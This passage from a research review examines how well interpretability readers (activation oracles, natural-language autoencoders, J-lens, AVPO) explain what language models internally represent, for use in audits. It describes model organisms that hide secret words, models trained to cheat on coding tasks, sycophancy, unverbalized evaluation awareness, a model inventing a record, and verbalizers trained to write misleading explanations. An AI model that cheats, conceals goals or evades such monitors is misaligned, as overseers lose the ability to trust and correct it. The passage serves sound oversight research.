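To separate facts stored in the reader from facts stored in the target model, Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They trained target models on 250 biographies and 250 interviews per person, using three versions of the facts. In the first, the facts fit the stereotype of the name, so Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the second, the facts were shuffled among the people, so Aziz is from France and likes skiing. In the third, all the names and facts were made up, so Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

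The target model then processed only "My name is" and a name, and the readers, which had not seen the biographies, had to supply the facts. The LatentQA reader named the right country 72 percent of the time for the stereotyped facts, 3 percent for the shuffled facts and never for the made-up ones. Of its answers about the shuffled model, 94 percent matched the stereotyped country instead, such as Pakistan where the model had learned France.

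Li and colleagues conclude that the reader was using its own knowledge. That is likely, but the results allow another explanation. The target model was also a Llama and may still have associated the name with Pakistan after its extra training. The model trained on the made-up facts could recall 86 percent of the countries when prompted for them, but it may not have retrieved them while processing "My name is", so the activations might not have contained the facts that the readers missed.

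Another of their experiments avoids both problems. They trained the reader on made-up facts and used an ordinary Llama, which had not been trained on those facts, as the target model. A reader that only translated activations would have scored zero. The LatentQA reader was right 12 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes 24 to 50 percent. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, but even a lucky guess of "Veloria" requires having learned the word, and only the reader had. The scores were about as high as in a related experiment where the target model had also been trained on the facts. A reader's accuracy can therefore look like evidence of what the target model has learned even when it depends little on the target model.

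### Cues in the question

The answer can also come from the wording of the question. Li and colleagues added false suggestions to the questions about currencies. When told that the New Zealand currency "must be" the shekel, the LatentQA reader replied that it was "indeed the Shekel". When the forint was suggested tentatively, the reader corrected it to the New Zealand dollar. Even harmless rewording lowered the LatentQA reader's accuracy by an average of 4.4 percentage points and that of Patchscopes by 1.4, with much larger drops on some tasks.

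Activation oracles can be even more sensitive to how a question is worded. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports a test on sixteen responses, using activations from after the target model had written its answer. The oracle was right twice when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and seven times when asked "What is the model recommending?" about the same activations. It passed the test only when the question listed the possible answers. An oracle's failure to find something is therefore weak evidence that it is absent, unless the same wording has worked in a case where the answer was known to be there.

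Listing the possible answers creates a different problem, because the oracle can pick one without using the activation. Oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" to every yes-or-no question. On a test for sycophancy, Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle was right 50 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. But when they ranked cases by how strongly the oracle favoured "Yes" over "No", a sycophantic case ranked above a non-sycophantic one 83 percent of the time. The oracle had detected a difference that its default answer hid.

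The order of the options in a question can also affect the oracle's answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then asked again with the options reversed and averaged the results. Averaging cancels a preference for whichever option comes last, but not a general preference for the word "evaluation", so the average is informative only when compared with the averages for other activations. The question also assumes that the model has a belief about this, and an oracle that must choose between two words can't report that the model has none.

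NLAs avoid part of this problem, because the verbalizer's fixed prompt can't explain why two explanations differ.

### Recovering the text first

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) introduce AVPO, a method based on text inversion. An *inverter* tries to reconstruct a short text from the activation at its last token. A separate language model then answers questions from this reconstruction alone. The inverter isn't given the questions, so they can't influence what it writes. A person can also check whether the reconstruction supports each answer.

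The inverter first learns to reproduce texts word for word. It then writes eight candidate reconstructions of each text. The researchers score each candidate on whether it supports a correct answer about the gist, whether it supports one about a detail, and how well its names and numbers match the original. Further training makes high-scoring candidates more probable relative to low-scoring ones, and the researchers repeat the process for several rounds.

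An inverter built on the smaller Qwen3-4B reached an overall score of 0.624 on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, up from 0.389 before preference training with AVPO. An activation oracle scored 0.423, a LatentQA reader 0.475 and the best earlier method 0.492. Qwen3-32B both supplied the training scores and graded the final test, so part of the gain may come from adapting to that grader. But in a separate test on harmful requests, graded by GPT-4.1-mini, AVPO conveyed the request's intent 77 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the best earlier method.

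These gains are in recovering the input. The researchers had a model write the questions from the source text and graded the answers against that text, so the text itself would score almost perfectly. The results show that an activation retains more of the input than earlier readers recovered, but not whether the target model recognised a request as harmful or merely represented its words. Training also discourages the inverter from reporting anything the model has added. For example, at the line break in the couplet, a perfect inverter would write "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and leave out the rabbit.

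The method is still useful for finding out where an answer came from. On one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, the earlier readers invented a patient's name in 87 to 99 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for AVPO. AVPO rarely recovered the right name either (3 percent), but it usually left the name out. Zhao and colleagues also tested the answering model with no text. It got the patient's sex right 70 percent of the time, the same as with the fully trained AVPO's reconstructions. Without that comparison, the 70 percent might have been taken as evidence that the reconstructions carried information from the activation.

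### Knowledge that the model cannot state

Bazzani and Mossing provide the best evidence that explanations can offer more than a model's own reading of the text. They looked for things a model picks up from a text but can't report. Knowing a writer's age, native language or period helps predict the next word, so initial training encourages a model to track all three. Its later training as an assistant probably gives it little practice in stating them.

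They collected 901 blog posts by writers in three age groups, 849 English essays by writers with nine native languages, and 996 book excerpts from three periods between 1700 and 1920. They removed documents that gave away the age group, native language or period. An NLA for Qwen3-8B explained the activations at four to eight random positions in each document. Qwen3-8B then guessed the attribute, once from the document and once from the explanations. They repeated this with 32 wordings of each question, and for almost every wording Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the explanations than with the document.

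Qwen3-8B therefore did better with the explanations than with the text alone. If the explanations had merely repeated parts of the text, it should have done better with the whole text.

It is less clear from the result where the inference took place. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the summaries for this NLA's warm start, so the verbalizer may have learned from Claude to call a passage "Victorian", then applied the label to activations that held only the style and vocabulary. Training another copy of Qwen3-8B to write the same summaries from the text would test this. If its summaries were equally useful, the extra knowledge would have come from the training, not the activations. However, scores rose early in reinforcement learning, when the verbalizer was no longer learning from Claude's summaries, which is evidence against this explanation.

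Bazzani and Mossing also checked whether the tests would work for a stronger model. They gave the documents to Claude Opus 4.8, which identified the attributes from the text alone much more accurately than Qwen3-8B did. The attributes are not latent knowledge for Opus 4.8, since it can state them when asked, so testing an NLA for a similar model would require attributes that the model can't report. The check also shows that the information was in the text. The explanations gave privileged information to an observer as capable as Qwen3-8B, but an auditor with access to Opus 4.8 could have got most of it by asking Opus to read the documents.

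### Controls

A text-only baseline should use the most capable model the auditor could have used instead of the reader. That model should get the same question and, ideally, the same training as the reader. If it does as well as the reader, the explanations may still be correct, but the test gives no reason to think they reveal anything beyond the input.

A shuffled-activation control keeps the question and the reader but swaps in an activation from another text. If the reader still answers "Pakistan" when the activation comes from "My name is Emma Clarke", the answer came from the question or from the reader's default tendencies. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* includes a similar check on models with secret words, which counts how often each word appears in explanations of models with a different secret. Most words rarely appeared in those explanations,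 but "book" and "song" appeared for many of the models, so finding "book" in an explanation is weak evidence that the secret is "book".

Shuffling can't detect a reader that recovers the name from the activation and guesses the country, because its answer will change with the name. Detecting this requires another reader that doesn't share the first reader's associations. Li and colleagues suggest choosing inputs on which the reader and the target model would give different answers by themselves, then checking whether the target model's activations move the reader towards the target model's answer. They had little success using a Ministral reader on Llama's activations, but AVPO's results with Qwen inverters show that a reader from another model family can work.

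Another test changes the target model while keeping the text and the verbalizer the same. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* applied one verbalizer to three versions of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word. In the part of the conversation where all three had processed identical text, each version's explanations named its own secret word at 12 to 25 percent of positions. Neither the text nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain this, because both were the same for all three versions.

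## Which individual claims are true

An explanation can come from the activation and still contain false claims, as the explanation of the carrot couplet does. To find out how often this happens, researchers split explanations into claims and check each claim against the target model's input text.

### Splitting and judging

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for the Opus 4.6 NLA on the kind of text that models see in pretraining. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 list the claims in each explanation that the text could confirm or refute, then judge whether each claim was true and how specific it was. For a text about Korean historical records, the claims might include:

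- a theme, such as that the text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty;
- an entity, such as a historical figure named Jungjong;
- a detail, such as an exact quotation.

The way a model splits an explanation into claims affects the error rate. "The text mentions a Korean king named Sejong" could be one claim or three: the text mentions a person, the person was a Korean king, and the king's name was Sejong. If the text is about King Jungjong, the explanation is entirely false as one claim but only one-third false as three. Error rates from studies that split explanations differently are therefore hard to compare.

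The judge also makes mistakes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found Haiku 4.5 generally reliable, though it sometimes put claims in the wrong category. Denamganaï had more trouble with a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When Denamganaï used a strictly worded question to ask whether a conversation supported a description, the judge rejected true descriptions. With looser wording, it accepted plainly false ones, such as a "time-traveling adventure" for a conversation about a reality-shifting adventure. When it had to choose between two descriptions, it favoured whichever came first. Given two true descriptions, it chose the same one in both orders only 28 percent of the time.

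With its final wording, this judge accepted 84 percent of the descriptions written for a conversation and rejected 92 percent of those written for other conversations. If a judge with these rates checked 100 claims from an NLA, and only 10 were true, it would accept about 8 of the true claims and 7 of the 90 false ones. The NLA would appear to be right 15 or 16 percent of the time, and nearly half of the accepted claims would be false. Stronger judges can do much better. In the false-start experiment described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted almost none of the claims from the verbalizer that had just learned to write false statements.

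### Themes, details and repetition

In the Opus 4.6 explanations, claims about themes were true more often than claims about specific details. The false claims were usually still related to the text. An explanation is therefore better evidence of what a text is about than of exactly what it says. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for their themes.

Repetition is a weak sign that a claim is true. The researchers explained the activations at the last ten tokens of each text, then counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared in the explanations of earlier tokens. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. This makes sense because the verbalizer explains each activation separately, so it is unlikely to repeat a random invention. But neighbouring activations are similar, so a verbalizer that associates the Joseon dynasty with a particular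 chronicle could wrongly mention that chronicle at every token.

A true claim may also appear only briefly. Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations of models with secret words included the word far more often at the start of the model's turn than anywhere else. In other tests, Qwen3-8B invented a record because a tool it needed was broken, and explanations from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to mention this. An auditor who ignored every claim that didn't recur would probably still catch the invented record but could miss the secret word.

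The other signal is how much worse the reconstruction gets when someone deletes a claim. Deleting true claims does more damage on average than deleting false ones, but the results are too noisy to settle whether any single claim is true. Neither signal gives an auditor a probability that a claim is true.

### Choosing between close alternatives

An explanation with some false claims can still help an auditor choose between two hypotheses if the claims that distinguish the hypotheses are true. Denamganaï tested this with lineups, each containing one true account of a conversation and several false ones.

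The lineups came from about 100 real chatbot conversations. For each conversation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote short accounts of the topic, the type of exchange, the user's actions and the assistant's actions. It then made up to eight rivals to each account by changing one or two claims. A rival stayed in the lineup only if it read fluently, its new words didn't appear in the conversation, and the judge preferred the true account whichever of the two came first. This kept the judge's bias toward the first option from deciding the result.

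Another language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, read the NLA's explanation of one activation near the end of the conversation and picked the account that the explanation supported. The score is the share of rivals that the true account beats, with ties counting as half. If the model picks the true account, the score is 1. If it picks one of eight rivals, the true account loses to that rival and ties with the other seven, so the score is 3.5/8, or about 0.44. Random picks average 0.5.

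A model can beat 0.5 without using the explanation, because an original sentence may sound more natural than an edited one. Denamganaï therefore repeated the test with explanations from other conversations, which gives a floor. For the Qwen2.5-7B NLA, the floor was 0.56 and the score with the right explanations was 0.615. The gain is the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right explanations cover:

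$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}=\frac{0.615-0.56}{1-0.56}=\frac{0.055}{0.44}\approx 12\%$$

If every lineup had eight rivals, these scores would mean the model picked the true account about 32 percent of the time with the right explanation and 22 percent with the wrong one. Guessing would give 11 percent.

Denamganaï also ran an easier version in which the false options were true accounts of other conversations. This tests *identification*, which is whether the explanation shows which conversation it came from. The harder version tests *discrimination* between true and false accounts of the same conversation. These are the gains for both:

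| What the model read | Identification | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 95% | 99.7% |
| NLA explanation, Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 12% |
| NLA explanation, Gemma-3-12B | 77% | 26% |
| Activation oracle's answer, Gemma-3-12B | 60% | 19% |
| Logit lens tokens, Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 2% |
| Logit lens tokens, Gemma-3-12B | 21% | 7% |

The NLA explanations were good enough to identify the conversation but not to separate its true account from close rivals. This fits the finding that themes are more accurate than details. The discrimination gains stayed about the same when Denamganaï reworded the true accounts, so the model wasn't just matching their original wording. The model was also able to use the explanations, since the score rose to 0.976 when Denamganaï added a nonsense word to both the true account and the explanation.

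The transcript's score is near-perfect partly because the lineups include only rivals that a judge had already rejected after reading the same transcript. But the gap is too large for this selection to matter much. Even a small model trained to detect whether one text implies another had a gain of 63 percent when it read the transcript.

Much of the missing detail may never have been in the activation. Denamganaï trained a probe to predict a numerical summary of the conversation from the activation. The probe's gain was 74 percent for identification but only 17 percent for discrimination, where the exact summary would have given 81 percent. The information was either absent from the activation or in a form that this probe couldn't read. This test used a single activation, so an auditor who explains many positions in a transcript would have more information.

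The other readers could probably do better than these results. The activation oracle received only the request "Describe this text.", and a question about the exact point in dispute might work better. It also read a layer it had not trained on, although its gains were even lower at a layer it had trained on (47 and 8 percent). The logit lens produced a raw list of 30 tokens, which is hard to compare with a sentence.

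A claim can be true even if it appears in only one of two readers' texts. When Denamganaï compared the oracle's answers with the Gemma NLA's explanations of the same activations, 71 percent of the concepts in the oracle's answers had no support in the explanations, and 84 percent of those in the explanations had no support in the answers. In the cases Denamganaï inspected first, the oracle described the conversation's content, while the NLA described the format and plan of the coming reply, so both could be right.

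### Rewarding true claims

The most direct way to reduce false claims is to penalise them in training. Bazzani and Mossing took three NLAs for Qwen3-8B that had already had 500 rounds of reinforcement learning and trained them for 50 more. During these, a language model judged the claims that could be checked against the text, and true claims raised the verbalizer's reward while false ones lowered it. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate.

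The timing of this reward matters, because the explanations became vague and full of hedges when Bazzani and Mossing applied it throughout training. A verbalizer can avoid false claims by writing only that a text "discusses history", but an auditor learns little from that.

Even the short version made the NLAs worse at naming concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. One possible reason is that the judge treats any mention of an injected concept as false because the concept doesn't appear in the text. The same could happen to an explanation that mentions "rabbit" at the couplet's line break. But this can't be the whole reason, because the NLAs did not get meaningfully worse at finding secret words, which are also missing from the text.

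### Estimating confidence

Another approach estimates how likely each answer is to be right, without changing the reader. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways of doing this, using four activation oracles and target models trained to hide one of 20 secret words. Each oracle answered 6,000 questions and was right between 17 and 65 percent of the time. A confidence score is *calibrated* if, for example, answers with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time.

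Asking the oracle for its confidence as a number did not help separate right answers from wrong ones. In one example, an oracle built on Qwen3.6-27B gave 100 percent for both a right answer and a wrong one. On average, it gave higher numbers when it was wrong.

For free-text answers, repeated sampling was the best calibrated method. The auditor asks the same question 20 times, with some randomness in the sampling, and takes the most common answer. Its share of the samples is the confidence:

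$$c=\frac{\text{number of samples giving the most common answer}}{20}$$

In the example above, the right answer had a confidence of 75 percent (15 of 20 samples), and the wrong one had 10 percent. Torrielli and colleagues needed only five secret words with known answers to choose how random the sampling should be. With more known answers, they could instead rescale the probability that the oracle gave to its answer. Rescaling was about as well calibrated and needed one generation instead of 20.

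If the auditor can list the possible answers, it is better to score each one directly. This method computes the probability $p(w)$ that the oracle would give each candidate $w$ as its answer, then divides by the total for all candidates:

$$c(w)=\frac{p(w)}{\sum_{w'}p(w')}$$

Suppose the oracle gives "secret" a probability of 50 percent, "blue" 20 percent and "gold" 5 percent. Its most likely free-text answer is "secret", which is useless. If the only candidates are "blue" and "gold", "blue" gets 20/25, or 80 percent. Scoring the candidates improved accuracy for every oracle, more than doubling it for one, and separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method. Torrielli and colleagues attribute the accuracy gain to removing generic words like "secret".

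Both methods can give high confidence to a wrong answer, which matters in an audit. Scoring the candidates can do this when the true answer isn't on the list. In the example, "blue" would get 80 percent even if the secret were "green". Repeated sampling can do it when the same mistake recurs across samples, such as inferring "Pakistan" from the name Mohammad Aziz. Good calibration on secret words therefore doesn't show that the same scores would be calibrated for questions about deception.

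### Training the target model

Dingeto argues that researchers should change the target model instead of the reader. The method, called RECAP, adds small linear classifiers called heads to the target model during training. Each head reads an activation and predicts something that the researcher has chosen in advance, such as whether a certain word appears in the text. The model learns to predict the next token and keep the heads accurate at the same time:

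$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta)+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\phi}\big(h(\theta),y\big)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\phi$ for the heads' weights, $h$ for the activation and $y$ for the correct answers. The first term is the usual language-modelling loss, the second is the heads' loss, and $w$ sets how much the second counts. After training, Dingeto fits a new probe to the activations, without using the heads, to test whether the content is readable in general or only by the heads that trained with the model.

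On the small models trained on invented stories, a new probe could read all the chosen content, and new NLAs stated it correctly almost every time. The private codes described earlier disappeared. The language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats (the unit of this loss). On Pythia-160M, with 64 chosen words, it rose by about 0.010 nats, which makes the model's average uncertainty about the next token about 1 percent worse. These are the main results for Pythia-160M:

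| | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the probe scores a true claim above a false one | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Chance that the probe still detects lies written to fool the reconstruction score | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Share of chosen content that a new verbalizer stated correctly | Near 0 | 0.44–0.46 |

The first two rows are ranking scores, for which guessing gives 0.5. In the second row, Dingeto again searched for false words that kept the reconstruction score high. This didn't work against the RECAP probe, which reads the activation, so wording can't influence it.

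The new verbalizer still got more than half of the chosen content wrong, so the main benefit is that someone can check its claims. If an explanation says the text mentions a compass, and "compass" is one of the chosen words, the probe can test that claim. But the probe could also find the compass without an explanation. The probe can't test claims about anything the researcher didn't choose in advance, and it would be hard to train one to detect a hidden goal because nobody would have the correct answers to train it on.

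Covering more content may also increase the loss, which rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats with 512 words and more weight on the heads. In an earlier attempt with 512 words, the heads got a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent, and a new probe could recover nothing. Dingeto fixed this by making the present and absent cases count equally.

### From checkable claims to uncheckable ones

Auditors most want to know about things they can't check, such as whether a model deleted its traces to avoid detection. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues write in *WorkspaceBench* (2026), an evaluation that Denamganaï discusses, that if an explanation's checkable claims are largely false, "we put low confidence on the trustworthiness of the unverifiable claims". They tested whether readers such as NLAs could find the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. For example, Qwen3.6-27B completes "The chemical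 symbol for the element with atomic number 26 is" with "Fe", and a good reader should mention iron, which neither the prompt nor the answer names. NLAs found much of this content, but nearly every explanation also contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted.

This is a reasonable starting point because the same verbalizer writes both kinds of claim in the same confident style, and standard NLA training doesn't directly reward either kind for being true. But an explanation with one false claim may still be mostly true. Denamganaï found an average of about 12 concepts in the Gemma NLA's explanations. If each concept had an independent 80 percent chance of being right, about 93 percent of explanations with 12 concepts would contain at least one error ($1-0.8^{12}\approx0.93$). The share of explanations with an error is therefore a poor measure of the share of claims that are false.

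Error rates may also differ by kind of claim. Claims about themes are more accurate than claims about details, and the NLAs in *WorkspaceBench* often found the right intermediate step in explanations that contained other errors. A verbalizer may have to guess at a quotation that the activation no longer holds, while the activation clearly represents "iron" because the model is about to use it. If so, the invented quotation is weak evidence about whether "iron" is right. However, Blank and colleagues chose many of their examples because a person could infer the intermediate step from the prompt, so the verbalizer could sometimes have inferred it too.

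Bazzani and Mossing's results also suggest that the two kinds of accuracy don't always improve together. Their extra training made checkable claims much more accurate, but it didn't bring a similar improvement in finding secret words or detecting the influence of a hint. But those tests measure whether an explanation reveals something, not how often it makes false claims about the model's thinking.

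Uncheckable claims could also be wrong more often than checkable ones. Because the verbalizer starts by imitating Claude's guesses, it can learn to write convincing claims about thoughts that the activation doesn't contain. Denamganaï points out that claims about the transcript are the easy case, and if an NLA does badly on them, there is no evidence that it does better on harder ones. In Denamganaï's test of whether a hint had changed a model's answer, the explanations never mentioned the hint, even though a probe could detect from the activation, with some accuracy, whether the hint had changed the answer.

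If a checkable claim in an explanation is false, an auditor should have less confidence in the rest of the explanation, but an overall error rate doesn't show how much less. For example, a false date is weak evidence against the claim that a model is trying to avoid detection. It would be more useful to know how often the NLA makes that claim about models that aren't trying to avoid detection.

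## Whether the state depends on what the model is trying to do

Many of the claims that auditors can't check against a transcript are about the model's aims. An explanation may describe a model as planning a rhyme, trying to avoid detection or wanting to please a grader. Such a claim can be false even if the activation holds the concepts it mentions, as with the supposed plan for "rabbit" in the couplet.

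### Goal-dependence and intention

Calling an activation "conditioned on intent" could mean that it is *goal-dependent*, so that it changes with the model's task or goal while the surrounding text stays fixed. It could also mean that the activation is itself an *intention*, a state that represents an outcome as something the model is going to bring about and that guides what the model does next. Suppose a model copies a sentence about a painting, and its activations differ depending on whether someone asked it to think about fruit. The activations are goal-dependent, but they aren't an intention to do anything with fruit.

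A model's weights and the tokens so far determine its activations, so a researcher can change the model's goal only by changing earlier text or training it further. Most experiments change an instruction early in the prompt and compare activations at later tokens that are identical in every condition. Almost any change to the instruction will alter those activations a little, because later tokens draw on earlier ones. A difference in activations between two goals is therefore informative only if it recurs when the goals are reworded and doesn't appear between two wordings of the same goal.

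Goal-dependence is weak evidence of an intention because other states have it too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state has a 30 percent chance of being an intention, and that 95 percent of intentions and 60 percent of other states pass a test for goal-dependence. Passing raises the chance that the state is an intention to about 40 percent (0.285/0.705), while failing lowers it to about 5 percent (0.015/0.295). The test is better at ruling intentions out than at confirming them because an intention to do something should nearly always change when the goal does.

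### Content and attitude

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes concepts, propositions and attitudes. An intention is an attitude to a proposition, which a merely goal-dependent state may not be. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", so one needs to know the whole proposition. One also needs to know the system's attitude to it, such as belief, desire, intention or supposition. A system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal, although both states are about the same war. Chalmers calls the search for such states *propositional interpretability*, and its long-term aim would be a log of a system's most relevant attitudes over time.

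Attitudes in this broad sense don't require a mind. Chalmers's example is a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. A goal differs from a belief in what changes it and what it does. Someone who could read only "70 degrees" off a thermostat wouldn't know whether that was the room's temperature or the setting, but could find out by opening a window. The temperature would fall, while the setting would stay the same and turn the heating on.

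The same applies to an explanation that mentions deception. Take the content "the user gets a false answer":

| Attitude | What the model would be doing |
|---|---|
| Belief | Registering that an answer is false |
| Supposition | Working out what would follow if it gave a false answer |
| Aversion | Treating a false answer as something to avoid |
| Intention | Setting out to give a false answer |

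A J-lens list containing "deception" is consistent with all four. An NLA explanation is a sentence, so it can name one of them, but it sometimes names the wrong one.

Gurnee and colleagues found a case where a model represented a word partly to avoid saying it. They wrote sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants and the Louvre, and asked the model to name a country that the sentence was not describing. Removing the J-lens vector for the implied concept from certain middle layers made the model about five times as likely to name that concept by mistake, but barely affected its ability to name the concept when asked to. An auditor who saw "France" in those layers and inferred a plan to say "France" would have been wrong, because the representation was helping the model avoid that answer.

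Attitudes may still leave detectable traces. Gurnee and colleagues also showed a model JavaScript code and asked it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose in the J-lens, but a probe for Python code, built to ignore the J-space, barely moved. Across this and three similar cases, such as imagining that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, the instruction moved the probes by no more than about one standard deviation, while real examples moved them by three to six. Supposing that code is Python therefore looks different from recognising real Python in the activations as a whole, even if the J-lens shows the same word for both.

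### Thinking about one thing while writing another

The simplest experiments on goal-dependence ask a model to think about a word while it writes something unrelated. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) asked Claude models to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about a word such as "aquariums". Both prompts contain the word and lead to the same sentence. Lindsey compared the activations at the sentence's tokens with a vector for the word from a "Tell me about" prompt, like those used to test the J-space. In every model, the activations pointed further towards this vector when the model was told to think about the word. They still pointed slightly towards it when the model was told not to.

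Lindsey then replaced the instruction with an incentive, telling the model it would be rewarded or punished if it thought about the word. In the 2026 version of Lindsey's study, these two prompts differ only in the words "rewarded" and "punished". The results were very similar to those for direct instructions. As a control, Lindsey put the word into other positive and negative phrases that didn't ask for anything, and the gap was much smaller or absent. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the prompt gives the model reason to do, not just on its tone.

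A mechanism simpler than deliberate control could explain this. Lindsey suggests that the instruction marks the word as worth attending to, so the parts of the model that copy information from earlier tokens copy more about that word. Such a mechanism could have developed to handle ordinary requests to write about a topic. A replication, *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, found the same gap even in models with a billion parameters or fewer, with no trend by size. The researchers suspect a simple mechanism of this kind rather than metacognition, in which a model represents its own states.

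In a similar test with the J-lens, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top J-lens token in several layers was "orange", and other layers showed words for the activity itself, such as "imagine" and "thoughts". When the side task was to evaluate 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", so the model had computed an intermediate step and a result that appear nowhere in the text.

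Without any instruction, these words almost never appeared. But comparing "think about citrus" with no instruction exaggerates the effect of the model's goal, because the instruction also mentions the concept. When Gurnee and colleagues mentioned the concept without asking the model to do anything with it, the concept appeared on most trials, and asking the model to focus on it added only a little. Forbidding the model to think about the concept left it at about the same level as a mention. Describing the concept as irrelevant to the task reduced it well below that level in every model.

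In a different task, Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, and told it that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. The prompt named two strategies, repeating the choice or switching. Before the model answered, only the strategy that suited the outcome appeared strongly in the J-lens. The prompt mentioned both strategies, so a mention can't explain why only one appeared strongly. That strategy is closer to an intention than "orange" is in the copying task, because it specifies what the model is about to do. "Orange" is what the model was asked to think about, and its presence shows that the model followed the instruction. Any intention in the copying task would be a separate state with the content "think about citrus while copying".

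### A benchmark and an objection

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, turned the copying task into a benchmark and tested 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. Each model copied 50 neutral sentences while following instructions about ten concepts, such as bread. The basic measure compares how far the activations point towards the concept with and without the instruction to think about it:

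$$d'=\frac{\bar x_{\text{think}}-\bar x_{\text{none}}}{s_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $\bar x$ is the average over sentences and $s_{\text{none}}$ is the standard deviation across sentences when the instruction is absent. If the average rises from 10 to 38 and the standard deviation is 2, $d'$ is 14. Llama-3.1-8B reached about that value, while GPT-OSS-20B reached only 0.83.

Other measures test finer control. Most models could adjust the strength of a concept when asked to think about it "at intensity" 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4, and in Llama-3.1-8B the strengths were almost always in the right order. Models could also, to some extent, place a concept at the beginning, middle or end of a sentence, and were best at the end. When told not to think about a concept, most could reduce it to about the level it had without any instruction, but barely below that. No model could confine a concept to a particular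 layer.

Kowalski and colleagues combined six measures into a score from 0 (no control) to 1, designed so that a model can't score well by doing well on only one measure. Scores ranged from 0.059 to 0.538. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller and weaker models, scored highest, and newer models in a family often scored lower than older ones. Two Olmo models were not trained for this task, but their scores rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training to about 0.4 at the end.

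One can object that "control" is the wrong word for these results. Different prompts produce different activations, and a prompt about thinking of bread produces activations that point towards bread. On this view, the model is processing a different text, not adjusting its own state.

The benchmark answers part of the objection by showing that mentioning the concept can't explain the results by itself. "Do not think about bread" also contains the word "bread" but has little effect, and the four intensity prompts differ only in a number. But the model may still turn "4 out of 4" into more attention to "bread" just as it turns "write a long answer" into a long answer. Whether to call this control is partly a matter of terminology. Either way, the activations are goal-dependent, but the experiments don't show that any of them is an intention.

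In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) designed a stricter test in which the goal doesn't name a concept for the model to think about. They computed a score from a model's activations on a sentence, showed the model that score, and asked it to make the next one as high or as low as possible. Most of the 42 scores they used had no obvious connection to the meaning of the text. One measured how sharply the activations change direction from token to token.

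When the models could write their own sentences, two of the five moved their scores considerably, Gemma-4-31B by 24 points on a 100-point scale and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. But these two moved other models' scores by similar amounts when writing sentences for them, so they could have succeeded by learning which sentences score well, without access to their own activations.

Baldelli and colleagues therefore fixed the sentence. They wrote the same sentence into the model's reply at each of 30 turns, so only the instructions and the displayed scores could differ between sessions. Each session also had control versions with random scores. The measure of control is

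$$C=(\bar y^{\max}_{\text{real}}-\bar y^{\max}_{\text{random}})-(\bar y^{\min}_{\text{real}}-\bar y^{\min}_{\text{random}})$$

where $\bar y$ is the average score, "max" and "min" are the two instructions, and "real" and "random" are the two kinds of feedback. If real feedback raises the score by 1 point under "max" and lowers it by 1 point under "min", $C$ is 2. If it raises the score by 1 point under both, $C$ is 0, because that change has nothing to do with the goal.

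Seven of the ten models showed no control, and the other three, Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, showed a small effect of up to 2 points. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B had scored only 0.136 and 0.249 on the benchmark by Kowalski and colleagues, so the two tests probably measure different abilities. The small effect in three models shows that activations can depend on a goal when no concept word explains the difference.

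### The same text with differently trained models

Further training can change a model's goals while the prompt stays the same. Gurnee and colleagues compared versions of a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks with a version that hadn't. They gave all the versions the same 40 ordinary coding requests, such as one for a function to validate credit card numbers, and started each reply with "I". At that token, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were prominent in the J-lens for the cheating models and almost absent for the other version.

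These activations differ although the text is identical, but this difference does not establish an intention to deceive. The words were already prominent when the model had only read invented documents describing ways to cheat and had not yet been rewarded for cheating, so at that stage they could reflect what it had learned about cheating. They became stronger once the model learned to cheat and weaker after safety training, as one would expect if they also reflected an aim. Training changes a model's knowledge and its goals together, so a control model should read the same documents but learn not to do what they describe.

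### Words the model did not choose

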